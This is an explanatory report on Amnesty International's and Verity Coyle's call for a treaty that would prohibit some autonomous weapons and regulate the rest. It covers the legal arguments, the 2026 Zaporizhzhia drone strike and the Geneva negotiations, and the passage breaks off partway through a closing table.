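# Verity Coyle and Amnesty International's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons

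## Who is Verity Coyle, and what treaty did she and Amnesty call for?

Verity Coyle is an arms control campaigner who called for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems while she was senior adviser on military, security and policing at the human rights organisation Amnesty International. Once someone switches it on, an autonomous weapons system uses sensors and software to detect targets and apply force to them without an immediate human command. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots". Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing a treaty. Amnesty wants a treaty that bans some of these weapons and regulates all the others, which is known as the two-tier approach. Coyle has since moved to Human Rights Watch, which calls for nearly the same treaty.

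### Coyle's career

Coyle learned treaty campaigning through work on conventional arms. According to *Verity Coyle*, a biography page from the Stimson Center, an American think tank where she was once a fellow, she spent ten years at Amnesty International UK, where she led research, advocacy and campaign teams. Their work included the 2010 to 2013 negotiations that produced the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for the international trade in conventional weapons. After consulting for Oxfam, she coordinated research and policy at Control Arms, a coalition that works on the treaty, and ran its ATT Monitor, delivering the annual reports for 2018 and 2019. She also specialised in gender-based violence and arms exports, and produced a practical guide for export licensing officials.

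She then joined Amnesty's International Secretariat in London, where she worked on the arms trade, inhumane weapons, armed drones and autonomous weapons. She also sat on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for the treaty. Amnesty co-founded the coalition in October 2012.

The date of Coyle's move from Amnesty to Human Rights Watch is known only roughly. Human Rights Watch's *Verity Coyle* describes her as deputy director for arms, responsible for work on landmines, cluster munitions, incendiary weapons and autonomous weapons, but doesn't say when she started. Human Rights Watch's *Deputy Director, Arms*, an advertisement for the post, gave an application deadline of 2 November 2025. By 29 April 2026 she was speaking for the organisation, in an interview that Brett Wilkins of the news site Common Dreams published as *As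 Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* (2026). If she was hired through that advertisement, she moved between those two dates, so her statements in 2021 were made for Amnesty. Amnesty was still campaigning on the issue in November 2026, when one of its programme directors called for "meaningful constraints" on these weapons, as Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) reported.

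### The terms

Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, defines autonomous weapons systems as those that "detect and apply force to a target based on sensor inputs", rather than on an immediate human command. The definition requires neither artificial intelligence nor lethal force. Read literally, it covers even a landmine, which has a very crude sensor and no operator when it explodes.

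According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022), which has a mandate from states to protect people affected by armed conflict, a person activates or launches an autonomous weapon, but the weapon itself triggers a strike when information from its sensors fits a generalised "target profile". A profile might be the heat of an engine, the radar echo of a missile or the outline of a human body. The user chooses the type of target but not the particular thing or person that the weapon hits.

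Amnesty and its allies judge autonomous weapons by whether they allow meaningful human control, which means enough human understanding, judgement and power to intervene that a person, not the machine, decides on the use of force. Article 36, a British non-profit organisation, says it framed this requirement in its *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024). Amnesty's submission uses the phrase throughout but never defines it. The Stop Killer Robots coalition has been more concrete. Its *Regulating autonomy* (2021) calls for rules that make users control where a weapon operates, for how long, and how its targets are specified. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that users need a functional understanding of the system. In this sense, an operator has a good deal of control over a weapon set to watch an empty stretch of sea for an hour,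 for missiles only, if they know what will trigger it. They would have very little control over a weapon released over a town for a week, even if they could switch it off.

International humanitarian law, one of two bodies of law that apply, governs conduct in armed conflict. Coyle summarised two of its principles in her interview with Wilkins: armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, and the harm they do to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain they expect. The law also protects fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves, and attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, as Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) sets out.

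International human rights law protects individuals against states in peace and war, and it governs police use of force. It restricts killing far more than the laws of war do, which allow soldiers to attack enemy combatants because they are combatants. Police may use force only when necessary, must first try to avoid or minimize it, and may kill intentionally only in the face of an imminent threat to life. Most of the diplomatic debate has concerned armed conflict, but Amnesty International wrote its submission largely about policing so that the treaty would cover both.

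### From "fully autonomous" to "prohibit and regulate"

Before it called for a two-tier treaty, Amnesty wanted a total ban. Its *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk* called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons and described drones under human operation as their "precursors". *Decisive action needed to ban killer robots*, an Amnesty press release of 27 August 2018, still called for a total ban, covering the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapon systems". It also called for binding standards to keep humans at the core of a weapon's "critical functions", including the identification, selection and engagement of targets. The release does not mention Coyle; Amnesty's speaker that day was Rasha Abdul Rahim, its researcher and adviser on artificial intelligence and human rights.

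The word "fully" is a problem in a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, because a government can support the ban, or at least say it has no plans for such weapons, while building weapons that are highly but not fully autonomous. Amnesty's press releases contain examples. In 2018 it listed China among the states in favour of prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons. Three years later it reported that China was creating swarms of small drones that could be programmed to attack anything that gives off body heat. British officials insisted in 2021 that they had no intention of developing systems that could operate "without any human control", but the United Kingdom opposed new legal controls and was developing a drone able to fly by itself and identify a target within a programmed area.

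By September 2021 Stop Killer Robots had a different structure for the treaty. *Regulating autonomy* called for a treaty that would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, and place obligations on the design and use of the rest. The word "fully" was no longer needed, since the proposal covered every weapon that fires on sensor data.

Coyle made her best-known statement a few weeks later, when Amnesty and Stop Killer Robots launched "Escape the Scan", a filter for Instagram and Facebook, on 2 November 2021 (Amnesty International, 2021). The filter used augmented reality to imitate features of weapons then in development, such as facial recognition and movement sensors. A large version stood for two weeks in the Westfield Stratford City shopping centre in east London, and a petition asked governments to support negotiations on a new law. In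 the statement, which Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots* carries in full, Coyle warned of "a nightmare scenario" in which drones and other weapons choose and attack targets without human control. She said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions was an assault on human dignity that would reduce people to data points and probably lead to devastating violations of the laws of war and of human rights. She called for a "robust, legally-binding international treaty to stop the proliferation of killer robots".

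Coyle was calling for a binding treaty and giving a reason to act quickly. She did not list prohibitions or mention two tiers, and the press release around her statement still referred only to a law "to ban autonomous weapons systems". The organisations' documents set out what the treaty would forbid. Amnesty International UK reported that in December she also urged committed states to negotiate outside the Geneva talks.

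In February 2023 more than 30 countries used the newer formula in a communiqué signed in Costa Rica, which called for international law with both "prohibitions and regulations". Agnès Callamard, Amnesty's Secretary General, responded in Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023). Amnesty then set out its own version in four points in its submission of 24 April 2024, which answered a General Assembly request for views. The submission names no author, so the four points are best attributed to Amnesty. Given her post, Coyle may well have helped write it, but nothing in the document shows that she did.

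### The four elements

Amnesty would first prohibit developing, producing, using or trading in systems "which by their nature cannot be used with meaningful human control". A state could not build or sell such a weapon even if it never used it. The words "by their nature" make the ban depend on the weapon's design. If a careful operator could keep a weapon under control by limiting where and for how long it runs, this ban does not apply, however recklessly somebody else might use it. The clearest candidate for the ban is a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. Amnesty argues in the submission that a machine able to adapt to subtle cues in real time would be inherently unpredictable, and therefore outside meaningful human control.

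The ban on "anti-personnel AWS" depends on the target rather than the quality of control. It covers systems designed to be triggered by the presence of humans, and systems that use human characteristics for their target profiles. The name recalls the anti-personnel mine, which the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 also defines by what sets it off. Amnesty makes no exception for combatants, so even an autonomous gun that fired only at enemy soldiers and never made a mistake would be illegal. The ban would also remove AWS from policing almost entirely, as Amnesty points out, because the police use weapons almost exclusively against people. Amnesty lists development, production, use and trade only for the systems that cannot be controlled. For anti-personnel AWS it writes only "prohibit". It presumably means the same activities, though a treaty would have to specify them.

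All other autonomous weapons would be legal but regulated. This is the least detailed part of the submission, with a single line and no specific rules. The coalition's limits on location, duration and targets are examples of the kind of rules Amnesty's allies have in mind.

The last element is a positive obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Unlike a prohibition, which limits what weapons states may have, this obligation would govern how they use lawful ones. A commander who left a permitted system running unattended over a wide area would violate it.

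### Six weapons under Amnesty's terms

Amnesty gives few examples of which cases belong in which category. This report sorts the cases below by applying Amnesty's wording, and Amnesty has not endorsed the result.

A drone that searches for people by face recognition and attacks them is the easiest case to classify. It is an anti-personnel AWS because it attacks based on sensor data, and a face is a human characteristic. This is true even if an officer loaded one particular face into the drone beforehand, because the drone's software still matches the person in front of it to that face.

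A police drone that fires tear gas by itself at a crowd falls under the same ban. Tear gas is meant to be less than lethal, but Amnesty's definition refers to force, and its submission covers both lethal and less lethal weapons. The drone would fall outside the definition if an officer pressed the button for each canister. In 2018 Amnesty International said that Israel had recently used semi-autonomous drones to fire tear gas at protesters in Gaza.

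A ship's defence against incoming missiles is also an AWS, and would probably remain legal. Its radar detects missiles, which have no human characteristics. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous systems against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. A supervised weapon is still an AWS, because a sailor who can stop the gun has not ordered the shot. But supervision helps to show that people can control the system, which places it among the weapons that the treaty would regulate.

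A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition as long as a person gives the command to fire. It can take off, fly and follow a vehicle without help and still fall outside it, because none of these actions is an application of force.

A munition that seeks out armoured vehicles is much harder to classify, because its target profile is a tank, which usually has a crew. Read narrowly, the treaty would only regulate this weapon, since a vehicle triggers it. A wider reading would count it as "anti-personnel" because its makers expect it to kill the crew. Amnesty's text is compatible with both readings. Article 36 took the narrow view in a recorded discussion of the similar ban that it proposes. It said the ban on targeting people is meant to draw a moral line against systems that sense people and reduce them to objects, while other rules would cover vehicles and buildings with people inside.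 The narrow view is also the more natural reading of Amnesty's words, but it means the prohibition would not cover some weapons whose whole purpose is to kill. A munition that circled for hours over a large area might still fall under the ban on uncontrollable systems, depending on how much control the treaty required.

Software that only proposes targets to a human raises the opposite difficulty. It is not an AWS, because a person gives the order, even if that person approves each name on a list after a few seconds' glance. Amnesty's positive obligation refers to control over "the use of force", without the words "by autonomous weapons". A broad reading would make such a brief check unlawful, but the obligation would not cover the software if read as part of a treaty on AWS. Amnesty's 2018 wording dealt with this case better, since it included identification and selection among the functions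 that Amnesty wanted humans to keep. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* treats such software as a separate problem that needs additional rules, and Coyle seems to make the same distinction. Speaking for Human Rights Watch in 2026, she named a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and the regulation of military AI as two steps for states to take.

### The Red Cross position

Amnesty's proposal is close to what most supporters of a treaty want. Human Rights Watch would prohibit systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate the others, so Coyle could move between the two organisations without changing her position. The ICRC's proposal is similar, with slightly different criteria. In *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (March 2024), it told governments that they should outlaw autonomous weapons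 that behave unpredictably or are "designed or used" to attack people, and put binding restrictions on the rest.

The differences in wording could matter to a drafter. Unpredictability is a narrower test than the absence of meaningful human control, and perhaps an easier one to apply, because engineers can measure how consistently a system behaves. "Designed or used" is wider than Amnesty's "designed", and could cover a weapon that was built to attack objects but is used against people. The larger difference is in the two organizations' mandates. The ICRC deals with armed conflict and the law that governs it, so its proposal largely leaves out the use of tear-gas drones over peacetime demonstrations, which Amnesty especially wants to stop.

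## Why does Amnesty say a machine must not decide to use force?

Amnesty's case rests mainly on the rules for police, which are stricter than the rules for soldiers. A police officer has to justify each use of force by what the person in front of them is doing at that moment, and Amnesty argues that only a human can make that judgement. Amnesty also objects on grounds of accountability, dignity, discrimination and public trust.

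### Why the police?

Amnesty International devoted most of its 2024 submission to law enforcement because it considers the problems there "ultimately unresolvable".

Amnesty also had a practical reason. A treaty limited to armed conflict would leave governments free to use autonomous weapons against their own people in peacetime, and a treaty limited to "lethal" weapons would not cover tear gas, rubber bullets or electric shocks. Some governments want such limits. In the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), China complained that a draft resolution confused "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with autonomous weapons systems in general. Russia objected to the draft's "undue focus" on human rights and ethics, and Iran called it inappropriate to include human rights at all. Five states, including Russia and India, voted against keeping the paragraph that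 mentioned human rights.

Amnesty's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would avoid both limits, because it depends on what triggers the weapon, not on where it is used or how much harm it does. The ban would leave the police with very few autonomous weapons, such as systems that shoot down drones over airports.

The submission relies on three main standards: the UN Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials (1979), the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990), and the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 (2019), which explains the right to life. The committee is the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights.

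### The argument from human judgement

Under the Basic Principles, police should use persuasion and negotiation to avoid force where they can. Amnesty argues that officers can't do this, or tell when force has become necessary, without judging people's intentions, their emotional state and the dynamics of a group. It says a machine can't make such judgements or talk anyone out of violence, and concludes that a machine cannot lawfully decide to use force.

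*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes behaviour that a machine might misjudge. Demonstrators may push and shove, wear gas masks or carry mock weapons without making a protest violent. Someone facing an armed robot may not know how to behave, and the software might classify their fear as a threat. Bonnie Docherty wrote the report, and its arguments are Human Rights Watch's, not Coyle's.

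Amnesty's arguments from the wording of the standards are less convincing. The Basic Principles refer to police ethics, which Amnesty takes to imply a human decision-maker. But the drafters wrote for human officers because all officers were human, so their wording doesn't show that they considered and rejected machines. General Comment 36 lists "lack of predictability" among the marks of an arbitrary killing, and Amnesty connects this with the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. But the Committee was probably referring to whether people can foresee how the authorities will apply the law.

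When the Committee addressed autonomous weapons directly in General Comment 36, it did not go as far as Amnesty. It said that states should not develop and operate systems lacking human compassion and judgement unless it was clear that their use would respect the right to life. It rejected them outright only for protests, saying in General Comment 37 (2020) that police must never use fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force against people at an assembly.

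### The dilemma of adaptation

A manufacturer might answer that better software could make the judgements that police make. Amnesty's reply is a dilemma, which runs as follows:

1. An officer must keep reassessing a situation in order to avoid force or minimise it.
2. A weapon either follows responses that its programmers fixed in advance or adapts to what it senses.
3. A weapon with fixed responses cannot keep reassessing.
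4. A weapon that adapts to subtle cues, such as a change in someone's behaviour, is inherently unpredictable.
5. Nobody has meaningful human control over an unpredictable weapon.
6. Therefore no autonomous weapon can both meet the standard for police and remain under meaningful human control.

The fourth premise is too strong. A system can adapt to its surroundings without learning as it goes. Engineers can freeze its software before deployment, so that it reacts to new situations but always responds to the same input in the same way, and they can test it in thousands of simulated encounters. They can also limit the damage it could do, for example by giving a drone that chooses when to fire only one canister and confining it to one street. Human Rights Watch itself counts limits on area, time and types of target as components of meaningful human control, which implies that such limits can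 bring at least some adaptive systems under control.

However, a commander can learn from the limits only the worst that a machine might do, not whether it will treat a particular person correctly. For a missile defence system over an empty sea, the limits may be enough, because everything that could trigger it is a proper target. On a street, the police may use force against some people but not against many others, and a man can move from the first group to the second by putting down a knife. So the dilemma is fairly convincing for policing, though not for autonomous weapons in general, and the reason differs from Amnesty's. A machine that adapts within limits can be predictable enough for some purposes, but the limits can't replace a judgement about each person.

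Human Rights Watch describes a test that shows how hard it would be to rely on testing. A researcher found that an AI model, of a kind a weapon might use, would have applied force to someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that the chair would move forwards. Adding data only made the model more confident in this wrong prediction. The fault was consistent, so anyone who knew about it could have anticipated what the model would do, but a police force would have to find every fault of this kind before deploying a weapon that used the model.

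Human officers may be no more predictable than machines. They panic, get tired and lose their tempers, and Human Rights Watch concedes that soldiers and police sometimes violate rights "egregiously". If unpredictability alone ruled out the use of force, police officers could not carry guns either. The comparison depends more on whether each can take instructions and answer for the result. An officer who hears "only shoot if he raises the weapon" will understand roughly what the commander means, can explain afterwards what happened, and knows that a bad decision may lead to prison. Human errors also tend to vary from officer to officer, while a software fault can recur in every drone that runs the same program.

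### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

When Russia explained its vote against the 2023 resolution, its delegate said that autonomous weapons could do better than human operators by making errors less likely, and that they reduced the risks of "the human factor". He referred to presentations given in Geneva, but the UN General Assembly record of his speech contains no error rates or comparisons.

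Human Rights Watch replies that a machine would lack the compassion that makes most people reluctant to kill, although it accepts that a machine would also be free of fear and anger. Much of the rest of its reply is a forecast that anyone is unlikely ever to build a system that interprets human behaviour in context as well as a person does. Many forecasts about what AI will never do have failed, and a treaty based only on this one would lose its justification if machines became good enough.

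At the same 2023 meeting, Egypt's delegate said that even an algorithm able to work out what humanitarian law permits could never determine what is ethical. One can dispute that, but a low error rate would not refute it, nor would it refute Amnesty's arguments from accountability and dignity.

### Who would answer for a machine's use of force?

Human rights law holds people and states to account, not machines. Under the Basic Principles, superior officers are responsible if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were using unlawful force and didn't do everything in their power to stop it. Amnesty International argues that officers can't know this about a weapon whose effects they don't understand and can't predict. They also couldn't take precautions against a repetition, which is part of what the state owes to victims. Amnesty calls the result an "accountability vacuum",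 a phrase it takes from Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions.

Human Rights Watch explains in more detail why the existing rules fit badly. If the law treated the operator as the weapon's commander, a prosecutor would have to show that the operator could have foreseen the unlawful act and failed to prevent or punish it, and nobody can punish a machine. Victims could try to sue the manufacturer, but American law protects defence contractors from many such claims, and most victims would lack the money and technical information to bring one. Making programmers liable for situations they couldn't foresee might also be unfair, and could encourage operators to take more risks.

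Commanders and states would still bear some responsibility. A state answers for the actions of its police and armed forces whatever equipment they use, and Human Rights Watch says that states owe reparations to victims. It also accepts that anyone who used an autonomous weapon with a clear intention to kill unlawfully could probably be prosecuted. "Vacuum" is therefore an exaggeration. The gap is mainly in individual criminal liability for deaths that nobody intended or foresaw. Legislators could narrow it by making it a crime to deploy a weapon without understanding how it will behave. But that would be a new rule, which a treaty could oblige states to adopt, so existing liability does little to weaken the case for a treaty.

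### The Zaporizhzhia strike

A recent attack in Ukraine allows a more concrete test. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The regional emergency service at first counted two dead and nine injured, according to a Ukrainian news report from that day, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026). The death toll later rose to three: a 19-year-old student and two men.

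The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian officials and investigators based this conclusion on several findings. The drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, and it had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator. It also contained a small Nvidia computer with images of the terrain and code specifying what kinds of object to attack. Operators had apparently programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software would pick the final target.

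That target was reportedly a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tank. If so, the AI had selected an object rather than the people who died.

The evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters computers from two other drones, but its article contained no picture of the fatal drone's wreckage. The claim that the drone was autonomous does have some support from before the strike. On 3 July, Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, reported a warning from a Ukrainian drone specialist known as "Flash" that Russia was using autonomous drones of this model on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia.

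If the account is accurate, those who programmed the drone to fly at a petrol station in a city should answer first for the attack, along with the commanders who ordered or allowed it. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action, and even then the attackers must take precautions to protect the people there. Choosing that destination put civilians in danger, whichever object the software then picked. Nvidia's connection is much weaker. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company doesn't sell the computer in Russia but buyers can get it through resale markets.

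So the strike is not a clear example of an accountability gap in the law, even if it is hard to identify the people responsible and bring them to trial. The computer may even have helped, because investigators could read in its memory what its developers had trained it to attack. They could not learn as much about a human pilot's intentions.

Amnesty worries about a slightly different case, in which the operators send the drone to attack army fuel trucks and the software mistakes the tanks at a petrol station for its target. Nobody would have intended to attack civilians, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody should have foreseen the mistake. In either case, the laws of war require attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, and nobody could have done so because the drone had no antenna.

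Amnesty's proposed ban on anti-personnel AWS would not apply to a drone that looks for propane tanks, because a propane tank has no human characteristics. Preventing a strike like this one would depend on the ban on uncontrollable systems, or on the still unwritten rules for permitted weapons. On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, responded to reports of autonomous drones killing people in Ukraine by calling for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, as AFPBB News' *ウクライナに「殺人ロボット」投入報告、国連人権トップが規制求める* (2026) reported. That wording might not cover the strike either, because humans had chosen the petrol station.

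### Dignity, and the objection that soldiers are lawful targets

Coyle appealed to dignity in her 2021 statement, and Amnesty International makes it a separate argument in its submission. Amnesty points out that the main human rights texts derive all rights from the "inherent dignity" of human beings, and concludes that police use of autonomous weapons would violate it. The submission gives little explanation of why this follows. Human Rights Watch fills the gap by arguing that respect for dignity depends on how the decision to kill someone is made as well as on whether it is correct, and that only a being that understands the value of a life can make that decision with respect. A machine has no such understanding, so on this view an autonomous weapon would violate the dignity of everyone it killed even if it never made a mistake.

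The argument is harder to apply to war. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy combatants, and an artillery crew shelling a trench doesn't consider the worth of each person in it. If that is acceptable, a ban on all weapons that target people seems to go too far. Human Rights Watch replies that the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law, extends the principles of humanity to combatants too, and that a human should bear the moral burden of each death. But this doesn't clearly separate an autonomous gun from artillery, because the artillery crew and the soldier who switches on the autonomous gun both know that they are killing people, though not which people.

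Existing weapons treaties provide a better reply, because they show that a weapon can be unlawful even when used against a lawful target. States have banned blinding laser weapons and anti-personnel mines, and the states bound by those bans may not use these weapons even against enemy soldiers. A weapon that fires at human shapes may also fail to detect that a soldier has surrendered or is badly wounded, and so is no longer a lawful target. This risk is a firmer reason than dignity to include combatants in the ban, although it would weaken if sensors could reliably recognise surrender.

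### Biometric data and public trust

Amnesty International argues that autonomous weapons could apply force in a discriminatory way, because facial recognition can lead to profiling by ethnicity or gender. Many police forces already hold facial and other biometric data linked to criminal records, and Amnesty thinks it would be a "short step" to load these into a weapon that searches for suspects.

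Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial systems that estimated people's gender from their faces. Error rates were at most 0.8 percent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20 percent in one system and above 34 percent in the other two. Matching a face to a suspect is a different task, and newer software may well be more accurate. But if a police force has stopped and recorded members of one group more often than others, even a weapon that matched every face perfectly would search disproportionately for members of that group. Collecting more data to correct recognition errors could also mean more surveillance of the people already most exposed to it.

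Amnesty's remaining argument is that autonomous weapons would weaken the public's consent to policing. Lawful policing, it says, depends on trust and direct contact with communities, especially poor ones that have good reason to distrust the state. Autonomous weapons would remove the human from the most sensitive form of contact, the use of force. This argument is plausible, but Amnesty supports it with police standards, not with evidence of how people would react. Human Rights Watch adds that a government could frighten people away from protests merely by having such weapons.

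### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

Of the three countries that treaty opponents are most likely to cite here, only Russia clearly told the First Committee in 2023 that existing law was enough. Its delegate said that international humanitarian law applied fully to autonomous weapons and did not need updating, and he opposed any binding instrument. The United States took a milder position, voting for the resolution but saying it was too early to negotiate a treaty because states first had to clarify how humanitarian law applied to these weapons. India voted against the resolution, but this doesn't show that it shared Russia's reasoning.

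The American objection has some merit, since even supporters of a treaty have not agreed exactly what meaningful human control requires. Still, states often clarify the law by negotiating a treaty, and Amnesty says clarification is one of the purposes of this one. The American argument also concerns only humanitarian law, so it doesn't address police use of these weapons.

Russia's objection is awkward for Amnesty, because if police use of autonomous weapons would already be "inherently unlawful", as Amnesty argues, it is not obvious why states need a treaty to forbid it. One answer is that the Code of Conduct and the Basic Principles are not treaties, and General Comment 36 is an authoritative interpretation that governments can dispute. The right to life is binding, but a government could claim that its system respects it, and a court might not hear the dispute until somebody had died.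 Existing rules on the use of force also do little to stop a company from building such a weapon or selling it abroad. Amnesty's proposed ban on uncontrollable systems would apply at those earlier stages.

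## Why did Coyle want the treaty negotiated outside the Geneva talks?

Coyle wanted committed states to negotiate a treaty on their own because every state in the Geneva talks has a veto, and some of those states were developing autonomous weapons. Her models were the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which willing states wrote without the largest military powers. No group of states has yet tried this for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the Geneva talks produced a mandate to draw up an "instrument" that may or may not be binding.

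### How one state can block a decision

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The convention's restrictions are in separate protocols, each on a type of weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would be a new protocol. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to build on that work. The group consists of government delegations and can only discuss and recommend. The parties set its mandate at annual meetings and at a Review Conference about every five years.

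Both the group and the parties work by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. A government that dislikes the idea of a treaty can block the agenda, the group's mandate, a sentence in the group's report or the final protocol. It doesn't need this power to protect itself, because it could decline to join the protocol. The rule mainly lets one state stop the others from accepting obligations among themselves.

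On autonomous weapons, the consensus rule has mostly produced mandates vague enough for every state to accept. From 2024 to 2026 the experts' group had to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary declaration, so a state could take part for three years without conceding that there should be any new law. Consensus has sometimes produced a ban, as in 1995, when the parties outlawed blinding lasers (NPR, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, 2026), but armed forces had not come to depend on those weapons.

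### The conference of December 2021

Supporters of a treaty wanted the Sixth Review Conference to agree on steps towards negotiating one. By then 68 states had called for a legal instrument. After five days the conference ended without agreement on new rules, notably because Russia and the United States were opposed, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*. The parties agreed only to go on meeting the following year, with no specific goal, as the campaign's own press release complained in UNA-UK's *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*. (UNA-UK is a British association that supports the UN.)

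Coyle, speaking for Amnesty, said the CCW had again shown "its inability to make meaningful progress". She called on committed states to "take the lead on an external process" that could bring a breakthrough like those on landmines and cluster munitions. She had some grounds for hope, as ministers in Austria and New Zealand had called for new international law, and the new governments of Norway and Germany had promised in their coalition agreements to act on the issue. Ben Donaldson, UNA-UK's head of campaigns, expected the majority to start work on a treaty in 2022.

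The closest governments came to Coyle's plan was the Costa Rica communiqué of February 2023. It was a political statement, and the governments that signed it did not open treaty negotiations. Agnès Callamard of Amnesty International welcomed their decision to work in forums beyond the CCW, where she said talks had stalled. Amnesty, like Coyle, therefore supported looking for another forum.

### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

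Both of Coyle's precedents were negotiated outside the CCW after talks there failed to produce a ban. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing states to write a ban, which they finished in 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations, and states adopted that treaty in 2008. The participants already wanted strong rules, and none of them had a veto. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

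That absence is the obvious objection to an external process, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would do little for civilians in Ukraine if Russia stayed out of it. Campaigners think it can still influence states that don't join, by making the weapon disreputable and leaving fewer countries willing to make, buy or transport it. Donaldson was referring to this kind of pressure when he said that the states blocking a treaty would have to decide which side of history they wanted to be on.

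There is some evidence for the theory. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, but over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile, as NPR reported. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed, and the restraint ended during the war in Ukraine, when Washington approved sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

Some members have also left the treaties. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munition convention in March 2025. Later that year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which is not bound by either ban, and they wanted the option of using mines against an invasion. The great majority of the landmine treaty's parties have stayed, but the withdrawals suggest that a state will keep such a ban only while it feels able to defend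 itself without the weapon.

This is a worse sign for autonomous weapons than for mines. Mines are old and fairly simple, and an army can find substitutes for them. Several armed forces expect autonomous drones to be central to future wars, partly because a drone that needs no radio link is immune to jamming. A government with a hostile neighbour might reasonably refuse to give them up alone. It would also be harder to check whether other countries had given them up, because inspectors can count mines, but the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update.

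The objection is much weaker against the part of the treaty that covers policing. A state that gave up drones that fire tear gas at its own citizens would lose no military advantage, even if its neighbours kept theirs, and its people would benefit whether or not Russia or the United States joined. The governments most likely to use such weapons on protesters might well stay out, but a treaty could at least forbid companies in member states from selling the weapons to them.

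### What the experts agreed in September 2026

For the first few years after Coyle's statement, the experts' group seemed to prove her right. Then, in 2024, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft called the "rolling text", which he revised as delegations commented. The group had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, reported that the 2025 annual meeting of the convention's parties lasted 31 minutes. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority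 of its members.

The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In the report, states agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems, which they had failed to do for years. They also affirmed that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and accepted restrictions on systems that can't comply. France's delegate said the text confirmed the approach of prohibiting some systems and regulating others, so in outline it resembles the treaty Amnesty wants.

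The description is broader than it might seem, and it avoids the loophole that the word "fully" used to leave. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained on the last day that whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, not on its designers' purpose or its main function. A drone that normally has a pilot could therefore qualify if it can also choose targets by itself. The chair also distinguished a particular group of targets, such as a formation that soldiers have identified, from a whole class of targets. A weapon is covered if soldiers tell it to look for tanks and it decides which tanks to hit.

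But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on cuts. Human Rights Watch listed them, and most affect something that Amnesty has asked for:

| What the group cut | What it means for Amnesty's proposal |
|---|---|
| All international law except humanitarian law | An instrument based on the text would not cover policing |
| Design and development | Amnesty wants to forbid states to develop uncontrollable systems as well as to use them |
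| Ethical considerations | The text gives no support to the argument from dignity |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | The text lacks the terms in which Amnesty and the ICRC define the worst systems |

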